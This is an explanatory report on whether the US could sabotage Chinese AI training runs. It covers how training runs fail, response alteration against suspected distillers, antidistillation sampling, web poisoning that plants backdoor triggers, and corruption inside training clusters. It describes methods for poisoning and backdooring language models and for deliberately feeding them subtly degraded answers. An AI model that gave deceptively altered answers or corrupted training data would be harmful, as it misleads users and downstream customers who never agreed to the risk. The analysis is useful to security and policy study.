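# Whether the United States could or would sabotage large Chinese AI training runs

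## What a training run is and what counts as sabotaging one

Companies in the United States and China build large artificial intelligence (AI) models through training runs, which are continuous computations on thousands of linked chips that often last weeks or months. Sabotaging a run means deliberately damaging, delaying or degrading it, or spoiling the model it produces. Whether US companies or the US government could or would sabotage Chinese developers' runs depends on how training runs work and fail, and on law and motive.

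Published proposals for interfering with rivals' AI development differ greatly in severity. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each can cripple the other's projects, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). At the mild end, three US agencies advised American AI companies in September 2026 to "subtly alter" their models' answers when they suspect Chinese actors of copying the models, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Deciding whether both count as sabotage requires some knowledge of how training works.

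### How a lab trains a large model

A lab, meaning a company that develops large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, starts with text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each next token from the ones before it. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, its parameters. At every step the chips process a batch of text, compare the predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and express the total error as one number, the loss. They then work out, for each parameter, how a small change would raise or lower the loss. The list of these results is the gradient. In its simplest form, the update is:

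new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far the parameters move. The lab repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training process in unusual detail. The largest of its six models has about 375 billion parameters. That model's main training stage took 450,000 steps of roughly 33.5 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens. Chinese labs work on a similar or larger scale. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, from a collection that includes web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents.

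No single chip can hold a model of this size, so the lab spreads the model and the text over many chips. Each group of chips calculates a gradient from its own share of the batch, the network averages the results, and all the chips apply the same update before the next step begins. The machines therefore have to work "in lockstep for weeks", as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip system, puts it. A training cluster consists of the chips and the network, storage, power and cooling they need.

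Training clusters break down often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from Meta of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 chips. On the platform of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, the researchers counted 38,236 failures with a clear error signal in three months, and 5,948 without one, such as jobs that hung. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 stretches of training in ten days, because of faults and because engineers kept stopping it to change the code. ByteDance still kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive up to 97 per cent of the time.

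A training run can restart from a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's state saved during training. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and copied completed checkpoints to storage outside the cluster. A separate program checked the loss every 30 minutes and returned the run to an earlier checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high for ten steps in a row. During the main stage of training the largest model, the team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, less than 1 per cent of the run.

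After the main stage, the lab fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Some of this material is worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts tasks, a checking program scores the attempts, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. This part can be short, and took 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model.

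A growing share of training data comes from other models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and labs constantly do it with their own models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields like mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. A lab can also send large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and train on the replies. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to its use to extract restricted capabilities from American models, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies they accuse: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

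### Where an outsider could affect the result

A saboteur could target almost anything that goes into a training run. The data comes from the public web and other companies' models, and the software and chips come from suppliers. Checkpoints are kept in storage that someone might gain access to, power comes over a grid, and engineers with the right passwords can change any of it. During fine-tuning, a saboteur could also tamper with the programs that score the model's attempts, because a wrong score teaches the wrong behaviour. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as examples poisoning training data on the internet, interfering with a data centre's power supply or with chip manufacturing, and physically attacking data centres.

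Some of these acts would stop the machines, and the owner would notice at once. If the checkpoints survive, the owner loses only the work done since the last one and the time needed for repairs, which might be hours or days but not months. Destroying the cluster would do far more damage, because the owner would have no machines on which to resume training from the checkpoints.

Other acts would let the run continue but make the resulting model worse. The engineering literature describes no confirmed attack of this kind, but it does describe accidental faults with similar effects. Faults in the data can show up in the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early jumps in the loss to stretches of text in which, for instance, a single token repeated many times. It also describes duplicated documents that caused small, regular dips in the loss but had no measurable effect on training.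 Bad data that barely changes the loss would be harder to find, at least with a monitor like the K2 Team's, which tracks only the loss.

A chip can also return wrong results without an error message, which engineers call silent corruption. Training averages the gradients from all the machines, so one wrong contribution reaches every copy of the parameters. If a thousand machines contribute equally, each copy receives a thousandth of the error, so a modest mistake has little effect, but an extreme or undefined value can ruin the whole update. In one case Wan and colleagues describe, the fault did not recur reliably, and finding the bad machines took more than eight hours of stress testing.

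A sudden jump in loss, or spike, has many possible ordinary causes, which an engineer would have to rule out before suspecting an attacker. The largest K2-Horizon model had 376 episodes of sudden high loss in its main stage, counting those on stretches that the team later discarded. The team suspects they persisted because the learning rate was held at its peak for most of the run. DeepSeek had repeated spikes that rollbacks did not fix, and traced them to extreme values arising from the model's own design. Good monitoring makes it harder for sabotage to pass as an ordinary fault. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese lab StepFun, reports fine-grained logging throughout the run and only one isolated spike.

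A training run's length also affects how exposed it is to sabotage. Barnett and Scher suggest that large main-stage runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, whereas a small amount of further training on an existing model might give other countries too little warning to interfere.

### Three conditions for sabotage

A workable definition of sabotage has three conditions. Whoever acts must intend to harm the run or the model it produces. The act must change, stop or destroy something the run depends on, such as its data, code, chips, checkpoints or power. And the owner must not have agreed to it. A supplier who ships defective chips by mistake is not committing sabotage, because the supplier intended no harm. Nor are hackers whom a lab hires to test its own cluster, because the lab has consented. The amount of damage does not matter, so an attack that delays the run by twenty minutes is still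 sabotage.

Existing definitions differ from this one. Barnett and Scher write of "substantial actions to interfere with AI development", which is broad enough to include an attack on a chip factory before any particular run exists. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. This is too narrow for AI, because a model can learn from corrupted data while every machine in the cluster works normally.

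Espionage differs from sabotage in that the intruder copies information without altering the run. The same break-in can serve both purposes, so the two are hard to tell apart in their early stages, but policy writers generally treat them separately. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists theft, sabotage and coercion as distinct hostile acts against AI systems.

Export controls may have much the same aim as sabotage, which is to slow a rival down. But they work by withholding something that the seller's government can lawfully forbid it to sell, and they don't affect what the buyer already has. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore classify them as nonproliferation rather than sabotage. Refusing service is similar, on a smaller scale. A lab that closes a suspected copier's account openly deprives the copier of data and puts nothing false into the copier's model.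 Refusing service, limiting use and improving detection are all ways for a lab to defend its own product. A defence becomes hard to classify only when it works by making somebody else's model worse.

### Five test cases

The table applies the three conditions to five acts. A kill switch is a function that lets an outside party disable a chip or system remotely.

| Act | Intent to harm the run | Reaches the run | No consent | Verdict |
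|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rival's cluster by hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clearly sabotage |
| Stealing a rival's model | No | No | Yes | Clearly espionage or theft |
| Banning chip sales | Possibly | No | Yes | Trade restriction |
| Selling a chip with an undisclosed kill switch | Depends on the purpose | Only when someone uses it | Yes | Disputed until use |
| Giving a suspected copier worse answers | Disputed | Only if the copier trains on them | Disputed | Disputed |

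A sales ban is not sabotage under this definition, because the act must reach the training run. Critics of export controls may still call it sabotage, since a ban can delay a run by months, longer than many cyberattacks would. But if delay alone were enough, a competitor who buys up the available chips or a bank that refuses a loan would also be committing sabotage.

When a chip with a kill switch is sold, no training run has yet been affected, and the seller may have included the switch for another purpose, such as disabling stolen chips. Selling the chip is therefore better described as preparation, and disabling it during a rival's training run as sabotage. Disclosing the switch only partly changes this. A buyer who knows about the switch and buys the chip anyway has accepted that it exists, but has hardly agreed that the seller may use it at any time.

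The hardest case is response alteration, in which a lab deliberately changes its answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. It is also the case that US agencies have recommended. On one reading, it meets the definition of sabotage. The lab could have refused to answer, but it sent subtly worse answers instead, which serves a purpose only if the distiller fails to notice and trains on them. On the opposite reading, it is not sabotage, because the lab never touches the distiller's systems. The distiller collects the answers, decides to train on them and can check them first, and a company arguably doesn't owe accurate service to a customer who is using it to build a competing product.

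Whether altering the answers counts as sabotage depends on how the lab alters them. Shortening an answer or leaving out the model's reasoning gives the copier less to learn from, which is close to refusal. Adding deliberate errors gives the copier something false to learn. The copier asked for answers but did not agree to false ones, so if the lab's purpose is to degrade the resulting model, all three conditions are met. The act would still be sabotage if the lab was also protecting its product, though that might justify it.

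### Who might act

A company acting alone can most easily affect what it already sells or operates, such as its own model's answers, the chips it designs, the computing time it rents out, and the software it updates. To affect anything else, it would have to break into someone else's systems.

A company acting for the government uses this commercial access for a public purpose, under an order, a contract or perhaps an informal request. A lab that followed the agencies' advice of September 2026 would instead be acting on its own account, though with official encouragement, because the advice leaves the decision to each company. A Chinese lab affected by its actions might see little difference between the two cases.

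Government agencies such as intelligence services and military commands have means and legal authority that companies lack. They can also conduct covert action, which in US law means activity abroad intended to have an effect without the US role being acknowledged.

An individual employee may have the access needed to sabotage a run but no one's approval to do so. The definitions of insider threat used by CISA and by INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security field, concern people who harm their own organisation. They would cover an engineer inside a Chinese lab who corrupts its run, but not an employee of an American supplier who misuses the company's access to a Chinese customer, although the harm to the customer would be the same. The supplier's employee would reveal little about the company's policy by doing this, but outsiders might be unable to distinguish the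 act from a company operation.

### Could, may and would

Whether each of these actors could, may or would sabotage a run are three separate questions. An actor could do it if it has access to some part of the run, the skill to affect it, and a reasonable chance that the effect lasts past the next restart. It may do it if the law and its contracts allow it. Whether it would depends on its motive and on what holds it back, such as fear of retaliation, lost customers or exposure.

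Whether an actor could sabotage a training run, whether it is allowed to, and whether it would are largely separate questions. An American lab can change what its own model tells a customer, but whether it may do so depends on its terms of service and the law. Whether it would is also a commercial judgement, because if it wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer gets worse answers. An intelligence agency might have both the means and the legal authority to enter a foreign cluster and still hold back if it preferred to keep watching.

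Barnett and Scher similarly distinguish the ability to carry out a threat, such as corrupting a training run, from the will to follow through, and say that deterrence between states requires both. They are unsure about each. The ability might shrink over time, because every attack uses up a method and prompts the other side to strengthen its defences. The will is uncertain because destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and past sabotage has typically occurred in wartime.

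## Altering the answers that Chinese labs train on

American labs can affect some Chinese training runs without access to Chinese computers, because Chinese labs train partly on answers from American models. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) urged American companies to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The agencies also advised them to watch for suspicious prompts and accounts, and to compare findings with cloud providers and resellers, since one campaign can run across many services.

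The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They consider DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The companies allegedly reach American models through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that conceal who is using the models, and switch automatically to another route when a lab blocks one.

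The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But one of the twelve, GPT-5, came out only in August 2025, and R1 was available before several of the others existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so. The conflicting dates are a reason not to rely on the list for any particular model, but they do not refute the broader accusation, which Anthropic's own figures support.

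The stated purpose of altering answers is to reduce what the copiers gain. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the agencies suggest it when a lab is highly confident, and that they mention giving less reasoning as one method. The agencies also say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. That could mean American labs were already altering answers, or only that the Chinese companies expected them to.

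China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US suppressed Chinese AI companies under this pretext, AP reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

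The ministry defends distillation as a technique, but the American complaint is mostly about how Chinese labs get access to the models. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission, typically with fake accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen login details. In National Law Review's summary, the ministry does not discuss the accounts. If Anthropic describes them accurately, calling distillation "common practice" is a weak answer to the complaint.

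Using a model against its terms of service differs from fraud, though, and Fortune (2026) presented the line between such use and standard industry practice as open to dispute. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes a committee report that calls for new legislation with heavier civil and criminal penalties. The committee evidently believes that the existing penalties do not deter anyone.

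### What the labs have disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to copy them. It traced the accounts by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was copying Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

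Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers, which cover seven Chinese labs. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributes to each.

| Lab | February 2026 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
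| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Not every exchange yields usable training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected, and some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's traffic consisted of their own customers' questions. The figures also come from a company that competes with these labs and supports export controls against China. Even so, they are specific enough to show which training runs altered answers might reach, and they suggest that altered answers could have harmed Alibaba by far the most.

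OpenAI has made similar accusations since early 2025. In early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said that companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were behind large-scale distillation of their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first such claims about DeepSeek's R1 drew a rebuttal in 2025 and resurfaced in 2026.

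Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The defences it listed in September include blocking requests, banning accounts and requiring proof of identity. Claude also now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes stolen transcripts less valuable. None of the listed defences involves giving a false answer.

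Leaked code suggests a measure closer to deception. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, became public in March 2026 and contained an anti-distillation function labelled "fake tools". A tool is a program that the model can call, for example to search files, so the label suggests decoys that would mislead anyone who trained a model on recorded sessions. But the function's presence does not establish that Anthropic used it against a Chinese lab. In September, Anthropic did not mention the function among its defences or report any case in which it had harmed another company's model.

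The clearest success that Anthropic reports came from refusing requests. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because safeguards against such requests hampered the attempt. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

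### How an altered answer can weaken a student

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on answers from another (the teacher). If those answers contain a recurring flaw, training on them makes the student more likely to develop the same flaw.

Much of the value of these answers as training data lies in the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The model's developer can shorten or summarise the trace. It could instead insert wrong steps, but those would also mislead honest users who relied on the trace.

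Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, looked for a way to harm the student while leaving the answer useful to a person. A language model never has only one possible next token. It gives every token a probability, and software draws one. The method shifts the draw towards tokens that are still plausible but would make a student worse:

score of a token = (log-probability under the teacher ÷ temperature) + λ × estimated harm to a student

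Software turns the scores back into probabilities before it draws a token. The temperature sets how random the draw is, and λ sets how much weight the harm receives. With λ at zero, the teacher answers normally. The harm is the estimated increase in a student's loss on a chosen test, such as a set of maths problems, after one small training step on a given token. Since the lab does not know what the copier's model looks like, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Testing each possible token separately would take far too long, so the researchers derived an approximation that covers all of them with two passes through the stand-in.

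In their experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. The stand-in was a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the student was a similarly sized model from Meta's Llama family. The researchers tested them on two standard collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. In one comparison, the teacher could still solve 70 per cent of the problems while producing traces that left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. When the researchers used plain randomness instead of the method, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 per cent before its traces harmed the student's performance as much. The method therefore works on a student whose design differs from the stand-in's, as it would have to against a real copier.

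Some of the altered traces were easy to spot. When the teacher was solving 82 per cent of problems overall, its working on a question about a girl saving for a wallet read almost normally until a stray phrase near the end. When it was solving 71 per cent, its working on a question about a painter's sales opened with a string of unrelated words and an apology that it could not help with sales. Both final answers were correct, so a copier who checked only the answers would have kept both traces. Reading the traces, or having another model read them, would have led the copier to throw out at least the second.

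Later work has concentrated on this weakness. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) tries to produce cleaner traces while keeping the answers useful. Its tests of the older method found visible flaws, such as reasoning that switches to another language after an English question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a generalisation of data poisoning, the placing of material in training data so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves in a chosen way. A lab that alters its answers, like a data poisoner, has to stay close to legitimate data to escape detection.

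Answers can apparently also pass on traits that no reader would notice in them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes experiments in which a teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote only sequences of numbers, and student models trained on those numbers acquired the trait. However, this worked only when teacher and student shared the same base model (the model before fine-tuning). A Chinese lab that trains its own base model on Claude's answers does not meet that condition, so the effect is of little use to American labs against it. The effect might matter more to a company that trains an openly released American model on answers from a closely related one.

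### Why the damage may not last

A lab that copies another model's answers can discard bad ones before training, and labs already put effort into this. Anthropic reports that over ten days in June, Zhipu passed 770,609 exchanges through a step that cleaned reasoning traces and used Claude to grade answers from another American company's model, and that Xiaomi also had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Checking works best for mathematics and code, where a program can confirm the result, and less well for legal analysis or business writing, where a slightly poor answer is hard to tell from a good one.

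Chinese labs also draw on several teacher models. The twelve models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek come from four American companies. If only one company altered its answers, DeepSeek could compare them with the other companies' answers, and any altered answers it missed would make up only part of the data. Altering answers would work much better if the American labs acted together, and sharing intelligence, as the agencies have called on them to do, would make that easier.

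The most direct evidence on lasting harm concerns reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, because in their tests a model trained with both did better than a model trained with only one. Their intuitive explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably.

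To test whether poisoning survives reinforcement learning, the researchers used antidistillation sampling on a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion. They tried three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Immediately after distillation, students trained on altered traces performed worse than one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost vanished at the two lower strengths. Those students also outperformed a model that had gone through reinforcement learning without distillation, so the copier still gained from the poisoned data. At the highest strength the damage remained, but the teacher had become too bad for any company to sell its answers. The researchers doubt that a lab would accept even the 10 per cent loss.

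The tests covered only small models and only mathematics. The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model is 750 times the size of the student model tested, and nobody has published the same test at close to that scale. Reinforcement learning is also best able to repair damage in mathematics, because a program can check the answers. The agencies say that DeepSeek also distilled legal skills and creative writing. No simple program can score those, so errors there might last longer.

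A lab that copies another lab's model can also weaken this protection by using that model to grade answers. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that Claude in effect supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. If the lab being copied altered those grades, it would interfere with the stage that otherwise corrects bad data. There is no public evidence that any lab has altered grades in this way, and no documented case of altered answers delaying a Chinese training run or producing a noticeably weaker Chinese model.

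### Customers who receive altered answers by mistake

The signs of a copier also fit some honest customers. According to CyberInsider, the agencies tell labs to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, and accounts used from several internet addresses. A start-up whose staff share one subscription and run programming agents overnight might show all of these signs.

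Even an accurate detector can make many mistakes of this kind when copiers are rare. In a hypothetical case where 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, a detector that catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers would find 99 copiers and flag 999 honest accounts, about ten for every copier. Anthropic gives no error rate in either of its reports on distillation. It tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation instead of judging accounts one at a time, which should reduce mistakes. The agencies' wording leaves room for different thresholds. Their summary uses the word "suspected" for distillation, which is looser than the high confidence that CyberInsider reports.

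If a lab mistakes a customer for a copier and gives them subtly worse answers, the customer may build those answers into software or a business decision without ever learning why they were worse. A wrongly banned customer would know about the ban and could complain or go elsewhere. The method must be secret to work on a copier, but that secrecy also keeps the lab from hearing about its errors.

Altered answers would also reach people who never opened an account with the American lab. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed the replies to users who believed they came from its Kimi model. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. If Anthropic had altered those replies, Moonshot's customers would have been the first to suffer. Chinese labs also buy transcripts from resellers that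 record their customers' conversations with Claude. To spoil that data, Anthropic would have had to give worse answers to the resellers' customers, many of whom may have had nothing to do with distillation.

Javaheri and colleagues see a similar problem in any defence that treats answers one by one. A researcher and a copier may both ask for the steps of a proof, and leaving steps out harms both. They expect a lab that does this to lose customers to competitors whose models are easier to use. They think looking for patterns across large sets of related requests is more promising, though they note that existing systems of this kind seem to detect copying campaigns only afterwards.

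### Poisoned documents on the public web

A saboteur could instead plant data on the public web and wait for Chinese labs to collect it. Researchers long assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained it to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. In this case, the model was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

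A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

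This makes web poisoning look more feasible, but the experiments differ considerably from a real Chinese training run. DeepSeek-V4 has over 120 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study and was trained on over 120 times as much text. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data. A saboteur's documents would first have to get through a lab's collection and filtering, and long stretches of gibberish are relatively easy to filter out. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, although the researchers could not say how the way it was planted affected the speed.

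The result would also be of little use for slowing a lab down. The language-switching backdoor left the model's ordinary behaviour intact, so a similar one would not delay the run or make the model less capable for most users. It would give whoever knew the trigger a way to make the model misbehave later. Making a model worse in general is a different task, and the figure of 250 documents is no guide to how much bad data that would take.

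Web poisoning differs from response alteration mainly in whom it can affect. A lab can try to restrict altered answers to the accounts it suspects, but anyone can train on a public web page, including American labs and universities. Web poisoning is also harder to trace, because anyone might have written the page, whereas altered answers come from a known company. This anonymity might appeal more to an intelligence agency than to a business. A lab that alters its answers can also say that it is protecting its product from a customer who broke the rules, which someone who plants a backdoor in public text can't say because they have no such customer or product to protect.

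### Protection or sabotage

The disclosures strengthen the argument that altering responses is a form of protection. According to Anthropic, the copiers used false names to get the answers and came back after it banned them. Alibaba, for example, quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned a first group of nearly 5,000. When bans fail, making the answers less useful may be one of the few defences left. A company also has a weaker duty to serve someone who has lied about who they are.

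Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. On this view, a weaker copy is better for everyone. The argument supports withholding dangerous knowledge, as Anthropic did when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. It gives less support to spreading subtle errors, because a less reliable model is not necessarily less dangerous.

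The argument that altering the answers is sabotage rests on its secrecy and purpose. Errors that the copier fails to notice may also harm other people. AP reports that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are gaining users in the United States, so deliberate errors in a teacher model's programming advice could end up in American software. The people who use the copier's model did not accept the risk that the copier accepted by taking the data.

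The agencies' phrase about subtly altering responses is broad enough to cover both giving a suspected copier less reasoning, which is close to refusing service, and inserting false steps to degrade the student model, which is sabotage. Antidistillation sampling is harder to classify because the answer may still be correct. But the method chooses each token partly by how much it would harm a student model, so a lab that used it on a Chinese competitor could hardly claim the harm was a side effect.

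## Breaking into a training cluster

Altered answers from American models can affect only the part of a Chinese training run that relies on those models. To affect the rest from outside, a saboteur would have to break into the training cluster, or the systems that control it, and change something there. AI models that are good at hacking may make such break-ins easier, but the saboteur would still have to damage the run once inside. Labs expect chips, cables and software to fail every few hours, and the measures that protect a run from these failures also give it some protection from sabotage.

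### Three aims of a break-in

An intruder might try to stop the run, to corrupt it without anyone noticing, or to destroy the data and checkpoints it depends on.

Stopping a run once delays the lab only briefly if the checkpoints are intact, because the operators quickly notice, replace the suspect machine and restart. To cause a longer delay, an intruder would have to stop the run repeatedly, and each stop would give the operators more evidence about the cause. Once they suspected sabotage, they could reinstall the software from a trusted copy and change the passwords, which would take longer than a normal restart but wouldn't destroy the model.

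Silent corruption harms the model itself. Each update builds on the last, so an error can carry over into every later checkpoint. The operators may notice a rise in the loss, poor scores in tests of the unfinished model, or a calculation that gives different results on two machines. But an intruder with enough access could falsify the figures the operators watch. To recover, the lab has to find the cause, work out when the corruption began, and repeat all training since the last clean checkpoint. A lab that deletes old checkpoints to save storage may have no clean one left.

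If a saboteur introduces errors large enough to ruin the model, they will probably show up in the training loss or in tests, but errors small enough to stay hidden may do little harm. The saboteur could instead damage one ability that the lab seldom tests, which would be harder to detect but would also hold the lab back less.

Destroying checkpoints and data can set a lab back much further than stopping the run, but only if the lab has no surviving copies. If it keeps copies outside the cluster, as the K2 Team did, and the intruder cannot reach them, it loses only the time needed to restore them. Without copies, it has to start the run again. It can collect web text again, but would also have to repeat the cleaning and filtering. Answers distilled from American models would be harder to replace if the American labs had since closed the accounts used to collect them.

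A criminal case in Beijing gives an idea of the damage an intruder could do. In September 2024, an engineer at a technology company used his old username and password, which still worked, to log in to a cluster that his department had given up. He deleted everything in a folder belonging to the company's AI games department. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) puts the loss at 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had developed itself. The deletion had been running for 17 hours when maintenance staff discovered it, and model training stopped while the company tried to repair the data. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation, and he lost his appeal.

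Prosecutors concluded that he had wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, so he may not have meant to harm the games department's work. If he did not, the deletion was not sabotage, but a saboteur with the same login could have done the same damage.

### How often training runs fail anyway

Operators would see any attack against a background of ordinary faults. The best-known figures, now mainly of historical interest, come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or between eight and nine a day. ByteDance's researchers cite Meta's rate of hardware failure as one every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned stops and some software faults. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run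 still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time.

Failures increase with the number of chips. If the increase is proportional, a job on 9,600 chips, such as ByteDance's three-month run, would stop about five times a day.

Five extra stops in one day might not stand out on a cluster like Meta's, because daily numbers vary. Over a week, though, the operators would count about 95 stops instead of the expected 60. They would investigate, but they would probably suspect a bad batch of hardware or a recent software change before they suspected an intruder.

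Silent faults are rarer, or at least engineers find fewer of them. Meta attributed only six of its 419 unplanned interruptions to silent corruption. ByteDance's failures without a clear error signal include jobs that hung, so most of them were probably not silent corruption.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such faults directly in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for returning wrong results. The errors in the gradients were fairly small in most cases, but the faulty machines could lead a model to end up with different parameters, and some caused spikes in the loss. Different parameters do not necessarily make a worse model. The results also do not set a limit on what a saboteur could do, because the faults were accidental rather than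 chosen for their effect.

### fast16 and the corruption of calculations

The closest precedent for deliberate silent corruption did not involve AI. *fast16* (2026), by the American security company SentinelOne, describes malware whose main components date from 2005. The malware changed the results of certain high-precision calculation programs while they appeared to work normally. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably get the same wrong answer. According to SentinelOne, a check on a separate system would have exposed the tampering.

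The malware was hard to detect. It did not install itself on computers where it found any of 18 security products. Nearly a decade before SentinelOne published its findings, someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. Almost none of those programs flag it even now.

SentinelOne could not identify every program that the fast16 malware was meant to attack. Its researchers searched software from the period for the pieces of code that fast16 looked for, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches pointed to LS-DYNA, an American program that simulates crashes and explosions; MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water flows; and PKPM, a Chinese structural engineering program. PKPM dominates civil engineering in China, where engineers use it to design tall buildings, bridges and dams, according to *A “Psychological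 Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a reply from the Chinese security company Antiy. If fast16 did target PKPM, somebody was trying to falsify Chinese engineering calculations in the mid-2000s.

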